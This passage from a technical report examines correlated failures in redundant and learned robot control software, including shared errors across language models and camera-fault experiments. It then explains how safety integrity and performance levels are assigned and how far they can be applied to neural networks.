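The overlap varied widely between pairs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. A redundant system built from the two would have failed as often as program 8 alone. Program 24 failed on 260 cases, but never on the same case as any of the Virginia programs.

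About half of the faults involved more than one program, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these shared faults. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's programmers had worked too casually, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Their own experiment used six programs in six languages, and they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voter compares outputs, so the test has to count coincident failures, not identical faults. Many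 of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence, and pointed out that a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities had also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson had the better argument on the statistical question. Their experiment has clear limits, though, since the programmers were students and no program was longer than about 1,000 lines. They restricted their conclusion to the one application they studied.

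Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate to 0.00004 of the cases, about 17 times lower than that of a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been more than 600 times lower.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separate development doesn't produce independent failures. They imagine a large population of programmers and ask what proportion would write a program that fails on a given input $x$. This proportion, $d(x)$, is the difficulty of the input. For a learned component, the population could be all the networks a developer might get by retraining with different random seeds and data samples.

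If $X$ is an input drawn at random from actual use, a randomly chosen component fails with probability $p = E[d(X)]$. Two components chosen separately both fail on a particular input $x$ with probability $d(x)^2$, because the choice of one doesn't affect the choice of the other. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[d(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d(X)).$$

The last step holds because variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. A variance can't be negative, so the product $p^2$ is never too high on average. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the product is correct only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur.

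Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and a network fails on 10% of these and on none of the others. Then

$$p = 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10^{-3}, \qquad P(\text{both fail}) = 0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 10^{-4}.$$

Assuming independence would give a joint failure probability of $10^{-6}$, which is a hundred times too low. When one network fails, the scene must be hard, and on hard scenes the other network fails one time in ten. For two networks, this is equivalent to a beta factor of about 10%. A third network would reduce the joint failure probability to $10^{-5}$, but the beta-factor model predicts almost no reduction from a third channel, so its estimate for three networks is ten times higher.

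The formula gives an average over all pairs the process might produce, and a particular pair can be much better or worse, as programs 8, 20 and 24 were. It is also hard to apply to a new product because, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*, estimating $d(x)$ would require many independently developed versions. A neural network developer could at least train 20 networks and count how many fail on each test scene. That would show how much the failures of networks from one training process overlap, but only on scenes the developer thought to include.

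### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to components that developers build by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(d_A(X),\, d_B(X))$$

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair is then safer than independence would imply. In the example above, suppose that hard scenes make up 1% of the total for B, as they do for A, and that B fails on 10% of them. If A and B share all their hard scenes, both fail on $10^{-4}$ of tasks. If they share half, both fail on $5 \times 10^{-5}$. They would match the $10^{-6}$ that independence gives only if they shared one hard scene in 100.

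Building the second network by a different method can also make the pair worse. Suppose B fails on half of some other group of scenes but also on 20% of the scenes that are hard for A. The two methods have very different weaknesses, yet an A-B pair fails on $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 2 \times 10^{-4}$ of tasks, twice as often as two networks built by method A. Littlewood and colleagues add that in a two-out-of-three voter, mixing methods can increase the failure probability even when all the methods are equally reliable. They currently see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

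Debugging may also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off between the reliability of each version and the diversity among versions. A robot maker would face the same trade-off when fine-tuning a planner and its monitor on the same difficult scenes.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Researchers can cheaply put the same questions to dozens of language models, so much of the recent data on shared errors comes from them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models were each wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong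 together on less than one pair, but they were all wrong on 51.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models are therefore equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39) \approx 2.2$ independent votes, according to the effective sample size formula applied earlier to trials in one room. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

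Kohli also checked whether difficult items explained the overlap, using disagreement among the 100 people as the measure of difficulty. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 14% with a finer scale. Eckhardt and Lee define difficulty by how often the components themselves fail, so this result doesn't contradict them. It suggests that an assessor who lists a robot's hard scenes from human experience may miss many of them.

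Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Some of the 17 may have errors in the answer key, which would make every model appear to fail.

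Buying components from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and one from another company, Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The paper reports no known public statement of a link between the two. It also reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

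How much shared errors matter depends on how the system combines its channels. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A protective stop that any channel can trigger needs only one channel to be right, so it can benefit from diversity that doesn't help a majority vote.

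None of these experiments involved a robot, and the error rates were far higher than would be acceptable in a safety function. Error correlations between models that are wrong on a third of items may not hold for failures that occur once in 1,000 tasks. The results are still good evidence against assuming that components fail independently merely because different organisations trained them.

### One encoder or one camera behind several functions

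Robot policies often share components. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), most vision-language-action models reuse a visual encoder pretrained on large collections of images and text. Developers typically freeze the encoder or adjust it only slightly. It converts each camera image into numbers, which the rest of the network uses instead of the image.

If an encoder produces the same numbers for a glass door as for an open doorway, no later layer can distinguish them from that image. A planner that relies on this encoder might then drive at the glass, and a monitor with the same encoder might not stop it, even if the two came from different suppliers. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) likewise warns that weaknesses in shared encoders pass to all the systems that use them. This explains why components could fail together, but not how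 often they do. To measure that, a developer could count how often two policies with the same encoder fail on the same robot tasks, then repeat the tasks with two policies that have different encoders.

A faulty camera can also disrupt several functions at once. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, on a simulated arm with a wrist camera and a scene camera. They blacked out one camera or froze its image, and left the other working. The table gives results for π0.5 when the fault was present from the start, with 150 episodes in each row.

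| Camera condition | Task completed | Joint speed limit exceeded | Sustained force above 100 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | 95.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 85.3% | 36.7% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |

With the scene camera frozen, the percentages for excessive speed and excessive force add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the episodes had both. Suppose the camera freezes on one task in 1,000 and neither problem occurs otherwise. Excessive speed then has a probability of about $8.5 \times 10^{-4}$ per task, and excessive force about $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$. Multiplying them gives $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$ for both on the same task, but the true figure is at least $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$, about 700 times higher. A safety argument that relied on the arm staying within its speed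 limits whenever it pressed too hard would underestimate the risk of both by at least that factor.

Suh and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded ten times with both cameras working, nine times with the scene camera black and five times with it frozen. It never succeeded with either fault in the wrist camera. In two of the nine successes with the scene camera black, the arm touched something other than its target. In simulation, freezing a camera tended to push the joints towards their limits, but this did not happen consistently on the real arm.

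Ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, but even a drop to 26% would be severe. The experiment did not measure how often two policies, or a policy and a separate monitor, fail together on a physical robot.

### Failures that an attacker chooses

The formulas above weight each scene by how often it occurs in ordinary use. An attacker can ignore those weights and look for a scene on which the defences fail. Suppose a planner and a monitor each fail on one scene in 1,000, and their failures are independent. Both then fail together on one scene in a million. If an attacker can find such a scene and recreate it, the pair may fail every time. The one-in-a-million figure is correct for ordinary use, but it doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed.

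Shared encoders make this problem worse. Many are publicly available, so an attacker can study a copy without access to the robot, and an input that makes the encoder fail may work against several products. The survey of embodied AI by Li, Zheng and colleagues covers attacks that alter physical objects as well as attacks on digital images. The same attack could also affect a whole fleet in one day, and failures on different robots would then no longer be independent.

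The probability of harm from an attack is the probability that someone attacks multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds. The first depends on people's motives, which no test of the robot can measure. The second changes as attackers learn, and it can be far higher than ordinary failure rates. Bensalem and colleagues cite success rates above 84% on a benchmark of attacks against software agents.

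A certificate should therefore cover attacks in a separate claim and state what an attacker is assumed to be able to do, such as placing objects in the robot's view but not changing its software. Protection that works whatever the network outputs, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone, is especially valuable against attacks. Using different types of sensors also helps, because an attacker may have to deceive a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. But this doesn't justify multiplying the two sensors' ordinary failure probabilities.

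### Which remedies reduce joint failure?

Using models from different families seems to help only a little in avoiding shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 language models from five families on true and false claims. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that infer a model's judgement from its internal activity, and counted joint errors, where the probes for two models accepted the same false claim. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Families differ in training data, design and developer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separate training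 data.

The gain was small because models that are often wrong will often be wrong together even if their errors are independent, and lowering the correlation doesn't remove those joint errors. When errors are rare, nearly all joint failures come from the correlation, according to the relation that Gottschalk and colleagues use. At an error rate of $10^{-3}$, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the joint failure rate from $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$. That is more than a quarter lower, but still 260 times the rate under independence.

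Greater accuracy reduced joint errors more in the same experiment. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes instead of the models' written answers, joint errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated, but the probes were right more often. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an assessor would learn much more from testing the actual pair than from knowing the models' families.

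The camera experiment provides some evidence for adding a different kind of sensor. Suh and colleagues compared policies with and without proprioception, which is information about the positions of the robot's own joints. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, proprioception reduced the share of episodes in which the robot dropped the object from 28.7% to 4.0% for π0.5 and from 42.7% to 6.7% for GR00T. But when the wrist camera was frozen from the start, π0.5 was in contact with surrounding objects for 19.5% of the time with proprioception and 12.6% without it.

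Using different sensors mainly protects against physical faults such as a dirty lens or a broken cable. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this protection doesn't extend to design faults in the software that processes the signals. Two networks trained on data in which nobody lies on the floor may both miss a person who has fallen, even if one uses a camera and the other a laser scanner.

A monitor that shares no parameters with the planner won't copy its errors exactly, but that isn't enough to make their failures independent. Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs separately, and the programs still failed together. A monitor is more likely to fail in different situations from the planner if it performs a simpler task with different data. For example, the planner could use camera images to choose a route while the monitor compares the nearest laser reading with the robot's stopping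 distance. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, recommends a similar arrangement, in which a conventional rule-based system takes over when risk rises. Even then, the maker needs to know how often the monitor misses unsafe paths produced by the planner itself.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at the lowest failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but according to Littlewood and colleagues, this was only an additional reason for confidence, and certification did not rely on it.

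Records from robots in use can also give a false impression of independence. If an operator investigates only the tasks on which the planner and monitor disagreed, the count will miss every joint failure. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two language models both accepted were false. They could detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers by using contradictory pairs, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", because a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This check showed that at least 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false, but it can't catch two models that consistently accept the same false claim and reject the true one. To find such errors, a robot operator would have to review a sample of tasks on which the planner and monitor agreed, using a source that neither relies on, such as a fixed camera in the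 building.

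## What does an integrity level mean, and how is it assigned?

An integrity level specifies how rigorously engineers must build and check a safety function. They can control that rigour even when they can't measure how often the function fails. To assign a level, an assessor identifies a hazard, judges its risk without protection, and defines a safety function to reduce that risk. The necessary reduction determines the level. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) explains in an overview of its standard IEC 61508 that designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures. Levels were introduced because systematic failures, such as software errors and faulty specifications, matter much more in complex systems.

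### Two scales tied to failure rates

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry and has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. ISO 13849, the standard for machine controls, including those of robots, has five performance levels, from PL a to PL e, the strictest. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) gives the failure bands for the SILs, and *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide to the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, gives those for the performance levels.

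| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Performance level | Failures per demand at that SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 4 | none | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 3 | e | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 2 | d | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1 | c up to $3 \times 10^{-6}$, b above | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | none | a | none |

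A failure is dangerous if it prevents the function from protecting people. A scanner fault that halts the robot unnecessarily doesn't count as dangerous.

The per-demand bands apply only to safety functions that have to act no more than once a year. IEC gives the example of a fatal accident that would happen about once in ten years without protection. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers the frequency to once in 800 years, which corresponds to SIL 1. The per-demand limits would be far too lenient for a function in frequent use. A protective stop that has to act 12 times an hour and fails on one demand in 100, the upper limit for SIL 2, would fail about once every eight hours. The hourly limit for SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or 114 years.

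### A protective stop, from hazard to level

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes at 1.5 metres per second, and a worker reaches in every five minutes to take a full one. The arm could crush the worker against the table. Hauke and colleagues give priority to removing such a hazard by design, for example with a weaker motor. If the job needs the arm's full strength, the maker can add a protective stop. When a laser scanner detects a person within a set distance, a safety controller cuts power to the joints, and the arm stops before it can touch anyone.

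The assessor then makes three judgements, as if the stop did not exist. The level starts at PL a and goes up by two if the injury could be serious, meaning normally irreversible or fatal. It also goes up by one if people are exposed often, and by one if they could hardly avoid the harm. Exposure counts as frequent if people enter the danger area more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than 5% of the operating time there.

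The arm could cause a serious injury and the worker reaches in every five minutes, so the stop needs at least PL d. ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association, gives criteria for judging whether the worker could avoid the harm. Based on a draft revision of ISO 13849-1, the criteria are speed, the user's training, the complexity of the task, and how easily a person could notice and escape the danger. Speed alone makes the harm unavoidable if a part moves faster than about one metre per second, which leaves less than a second to react. The protective stop therefore needs PL e.

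Slowing the arm to 250 millimetres per second could lower the requirement to PL d, provided that a trained worker can see the arm coming and has room to move away. But Hauke and colleagues don't allow an assessor to rely on ordinary control software to keep the arm slow, because the software could fail. The assessor could rely on a separate safety function that limits the speed, but that function would need its own level.

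These judgements are coarse. If a worker reaches in every 14 minutes instead of every 16, the required level can rise by one, and going from d to e requires a tenfold lower failure rate. Hauke and colleagues also allow a reduction of one level if the hazardous event is improbable, for instance because similar machines have a good accident record, but a new kind of robot has no such record.

Next, the maker adds up the failure rates of everything the stop depends on. Suppose the scanner fails dangerously at $4 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, the safety controller at $10^{-8}$, and each of the six joint drives at $10^{-8}$. The total is

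$$4 \times 10^{-8} + 10^{-8} + 6 \times 10^{-8} = 1.1 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour,}$$

which is in the band for PL d and just misses PL e. This sum is the union bound for a series combination.

The total depends on how the maker defines the function. Hauke and colleagues describe a guard door with five drives behind it and recommend counting only the two that can injure a person standing there. If the robot's maker could leave out three of the six joints, the total would drop to $8 \times 10^{-8}$ and the stop would reach PL e without any change to the machine. Leaving them out would be hard to justify, because every joint moves the gripper. The maker would do better to slow the arm or buy more reliable parts.

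### Levels for cars

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. A class below them, QM, covers cases where ordinary quality management is enough. The assessor grades the severity of the possible injury from S1 to S3, exposure to the situation from E1 to E4, and controllability from C1 to C3, where C3 means that drivers and other road users could hardly prevent the harm. A table in the standard gives the ASIL for each combination, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

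An ASIL isn't calculated from a failure rate and can't be converted into one. In an example from Werling and colleagues, an automated car meets a vehicle partly blocking its lane about once every 50 hours. They allow $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour from this situation and assume that one collision in ten is fatal, so the car can cause at most $10^{-8}$ such collisions per hour, or one collision per two million encounters. On the IEC 61508 scale, that rate is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. But the situation is graded S3, E2 and C3, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B, the second-lowest level, for which ISO 26262 does not require a calculation of the hardware failure rate.

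Controllability can allow complex software to have a lower integrity level. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system in which a violent steering movement would be uncontrollable and therefore calls for ASIL D. A simple limiter on the steering force can meet that requirement. The driver can correct any error within the limit, so the software that finds the lane usually needs only QM. This approach doesn't work for a driverless car or a robot working alone, because nobody is there to correct the errors.

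### Calculated hardware, prescribed software

For hardware, ISO 13849 uses the mean time to dangerous failure, which is the inverse of the failure rate. A channel with a mean time of 100 years has a rate of $1/(100 \times 8{,}760) = 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which would be PL c. Reliable parts alone are not enough to reach PL e, because in most designs the standard gives no credit for a mean time above 100 years. The maker also needs two channels, so that a single fault can't disable the function, and self-tests that detect most dangerous faults.

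Software has no such rate to look up. Carrone gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up in 1996 about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. Its two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's movements, had identical hardware and software. In both, the software tried to store a number too large for the space provided, and the units shut down within about 72 milliseconds of each other, although neither had worn out. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that techniques developed for random hardware failures do not uncover such design problems.

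For software, a level therefore prescribes methods. In Werling and colleagues' car, the program that takes the two-out-of-three vote must meet ASIL B, so the developers must analyse its code with automatic tools and run tests that execute every line and every branch. A contributor to *What do we know about software reliability?*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, explains that IEC 61508 deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failures and instead rates each element's "systematic capability". Software with a capability of 3 may carry out a SIL 3 function, and developers can claim a higher capability by using more of the listed techniques. The lists were written for hand-coded programs, so it is unclear whether learned software can hold a level.

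The $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ calculated for the robot's protective stop therefore covers only worn-out parts, not programming errors, a scanner mounted too high, or a stopping distance measured with an empty gripper. Such errors are common. A study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, cited by IEC, traced 44% of 34 control-system incidents to the specification and another 21% to design, installation or commissioning. A certificate that presents the calculated rate as the failure rate of the whole function omits what may be the function's main source of failure.

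### Does more rigour produce the implied rate?

Carrone says that the choice of methods for each SIL rests on value judgements. Software built by faithfully following the methods for SIL 3 does not necessarily fail at a rate within the SIL 3 band, and even if it did, nobody could prove it.

Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, goes further and finds no technical basis for the link between methods and rates. He tests the link with a formula. Suppose software enters a test of $T$ hours with $N$ dangerous faults, and the developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at rate $\lambda$ survives the test with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$, so on average it contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda T}$ to the failure rate afterwards. This contribution is largest when $\lambda = 1/T$, because faults that fail more often are usually found and rarer ones do little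 damage. The failure rate after the test is therefore at most

$$\frac{N}{eT}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

Bishop applied this formula to a real program of 200,000 lines developed by SIL 1 methods. He estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained before a final test of 1,060 hours. The formula guarantees only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which fits the estimate but is far too short to demonstrate SIL 1. The system was acceptable only because other protections would limit the harm.

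Program size is part of the problem, because the level prescribes the same methods for a program ten times as long, and those methods leave about ten times as many faults in it. Bishop expects a 10,000-line program from the same process to contain 0.05 dangerous faults on average, and concludes that it would meet SIL 1. That is true only with the 10,000 hours of testing he assumes elsewhere in the article. After 1,060 hours, the bound would be $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, which still misses the SIL 1 target.

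By the same formula, moving up one level with the same amount of testing means removing nine out of ten remaining dangerous faults. Ladkin (2005) reports less than one defect per 1,000 lines for good current practice, and about 0.24 per 1,000 executable lines for C programs written under a stringent procedure by Les Hatton, a software researcher. The two line counts are not strictly comparable, but the figures suggest that more rigour reduces defects by a factor of perhaps four, well short of the tenfold improvement that one level implies.

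The best reply to the critics comes from railways. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, argues that systematic failures do have a rate, even if nobody can predict it, because the conditions that trigger a hidden fault arise unpredictably. He estimated that SIL 4 signalling equipment had run for about 710 million hours, counting four types of interlocking (which prevent signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes) and the on-board units of the European train control system. He knew of no accident caused by their failure. Assuming one accident to be cautious, he arrived at a rate of $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. The stricter zero-failure bound, at 95% confidence, is $4.2 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, which is still within the SIL 4 band. Short estimated the hours partly from manufacturers' data sheets, but he left out many products for which he had no figures.

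This is strong evidence that signalling engineers build very safe equipment, but weaker evidence for the SIL bands, which are defined by the rate of dangerous failures, not accidents. A signal that wrongly shows green is a dangerous failure, but it does no harm if no train is near. If one dangerous failure in 100 led to an accident, the data would be compatible with up to $4.2 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, which is only SIL 2. Short had heard first-hand of two or three such failures, one of them during testing before the system entered service, and found almost no published records.

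Short's data also cover only SIL 4, so they can't show that equipment built with less rigour fails more often. The European standard for railway software prescribes the same methods for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2. If SIL 4 software is ten times safer than SIL 3 software, the prescribed methods can't be the reason. A robot maker can reasonably treat a high level as evidence of careful work, but needs separate evidence for any failure rate.

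### Scoring common causes

ISO 13849 deals with common causes in two-channel designs through a checklist of eight measures.

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
| Physical separation of the channels' signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overload | 15 |
| Protection against heat, vibration and other environmental conditions | 10 |
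| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of possible common causes during development | 5 |
| Training of designers and maintenance staff | 5 |

The maker gets all the points for a measure or none, and needs 65 in total. According to Hauke and colleagues, the standard's calculations treat a score of 65 as a beta factor of 2%. For channels with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years, common causes would contribute $0.02 \times 1.1 \times 10^{-6} = 2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ failures per hour, which still allows PL e. With a beta factor of 10%, they would contribute $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, which rules out PL e. The beta factor can therefore decide the level, yet the checklist, like the scoring table for nuclear plants, rests on judgement.

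Two identical channels can pass without any points for diversity, because separation, overload protection, and protection against interference and environmental conditions add up to exactly the required 65 points. This is reasonable for relays, which seldom wear out at the same time. But two copies of the same person-detection program would also pass, even though both would miss the same person. IEC (2010) limits the common-cause method in part 6 of IEC 61508 to hardware-related failures. Hauke and colleagues treat systematic failures separately, through a list of design measures, and warn that an overvoltage could disable two standard controllers together even if they were of different types.

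### Splitting a requirement between two elements

The highest levels are expensive, so makers often divide a requirement between two elements, each built to a lower level. ISO 26262 calls this ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two at B, or one at C and one at A. An ASIL C requirement can become one at B and one at A, and an ASIL B requirement can become two at A. One element can also keep the full level while the other needs only QM, which is useful when a simple monitor supervises a complex controller. Decomposition allows each element to be developed less rigorously, but it does not relax the limits on random hardware failures.

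The two elements must be sufficiently independent, and the developers must show this in a dependent-failure analysis. They look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, clock, software library or misunderstood specification. They also look for cascades, in which a fault in one element makes the other fail, for instance by overwriting its memory. The analysis is mostly qualitative, so it can establish that two programs run on separate processors, but not how often both would misjudge the same scene.

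Each element must also meet the original safety requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues found that this rules out decomposition for their camera, radar and lidar channels, because each occasionally misses an obstacle even when nothing is broken. Every channel therefore had to keep ASIL B, despite the voting. A robot maker who wants to split a requirement between two learned detectors would face the same problem.

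The corresponding rule in IEC 61508 uses systematic capability. If a dangerous failure requires separate systematic faults in two sufficiently independent elements, each with a capability of 2, the pair counts as having a capability of 3. Combining elements in this way can raise the capability by only one level, however many are added. In 2005, Bishop criticised the standard for giving no credit to diverse subsystems. The 2010 edition added this rule, which partly addresses his criticism.

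If two channels really are independent and each fails on one demand in 100, they would fail together on one in 10,000. That is an improvement of two levels, so the rule is cautious in allowing only one. The one-level improvement, to one failure in 1,000 demands, would still be correct with a beta factor of about 9%. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three separately written programs cut failures by a factor of about 17, so a tenfold gain is plausible on average. But their worst pair would have gained nothing, because one program failed on every case where the other did. The rule is safe only if the dependent-failure analysis can identify such pairs, and Knight and Leveson found that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated.

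### One level per function

A level applies to a single safety function, not to a whole system. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper on railway applications, includes a table of SILs that gives the tolerable rates "per hour and per function". It cites the Copenhagen metro, where the interlocking is SIL 4 and the control of the train doors is SIL 3.

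Suppose a mobile robot has ten safety functions, including a protective stop, a speed limit, a force limit and a brake that holds the arm up when the power fails. Each fails dangerously at $10^{-7}$ per hour, the boundary between PL d and PL e. By the union bound, the rate at which the robot loses at least one of them can be as high as

$$10 \times 10^{-7} = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour,}$$

which is the boundary between PL d and PL c. A fleet of 1,000 such robots running day and night would lose a given function about 0.9 times a year, but would lose one function or another about nine times a year.

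The true total may be lower because safety functions often share parts. If a common safety controller accounts for $4 \times 10^{-8}$ of each function's rate, the sum counts that controller ten times. Counting it once gives $4 \times 10^{-8} + 10 \times 6 \times 10^{-8} = 6.4 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. However, a failure of the shared controller would disable all ten protections at once, so the lower total is not a reason to prefer it.

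Even the corrected total differs from the rate at which the robot causes harm. A failed safety function can lead to injury only when someone needs it, and a robot can cause harm even when all its safety functions work. For example, a PL e protective stop does not protect a person lying on the floor below the scanner's beam, and no stop prevents a care robot from bringing the wrong medicine.

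## Can learned robot control software be given an integrity level?

A neural network that controls a hazard can be required to meet a high integrity level, but showing that it does is much harder. Some safety engineers would treat the network as a black box and compare its error rate with the failure rate the level allows. Others think integrity levels don't suit learned software and would ask the maker for an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The maker can also avoid the problem by applying the requirement only to a simple monitor or protective stop that can override the network.

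### The network as a black box

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that an assessor can set the safety integrity level (SIL) without looking inside the control system, because the level depends on what happens if the system misbehaves. A nursing robot that gives out medicine or carries patients therefore needs a SIL whether its software is learned or hand-written. The same rule appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

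Braband and Schäbe would meet the integrity level by letting the network use part of the budget for random dangerous failures. At SIL 1, a function that rarely has to act may fail on at most one demand in ten. They divide this probability of 0.1 into 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm.

Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. They assume that the number has a normal distribution in each group, and they estimate the mean and standard deviation from samples. Since both estimates could be wrong, they replace them with pessimistic confidence limits, each of which has a probability $\gamma$ of not being pessimistic enough. If $\alpha$ is the probability of a dangerous error calculated from these limits, the algorithm stays within its budget when

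$$\alpha + 2\gamma \le 0.05,$$

for example with $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.0125$.

An error probability of 0.025 places the decision threshold about two standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of a few hundred objects will include several that far out. SIL 4 requires an error probability a thousand times smaller. This moves the threshold to about four standard deviations, where only one object in 40,000 lies beyond it, and the result depends on the distribution still being normal there. Braband and Schäbe assume that it is and call their example academic, but nobody knows the distribution for camera images.

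A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are systematic, and it is also misleading to count them as random, like wear. Chance only determines when a difficult input arrives, so the error probability applies to only one operational design domain (ODD).

Braband and Schäbe require assessors to look inside the network, although this may not be necessary for setting the level. The developer has to disclose the model, justify its form and show that the training data represent real use. Braband and Schäbe considered relying on a record of failure-free operation instead, but SIL 4 would require 300 million hours. In 2020 they knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application. They posed a much smaller problem as a research challenge: to justify, under a recognised safety standard, a classifier that separates two sets of points on a plane.

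### Methods meant for hand-written code

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, lists the development methods for each level in tables. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) conclude in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* that the 2010 edition practically forbids AI in many critical systems. One table marks AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. They explain that AI can make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification.

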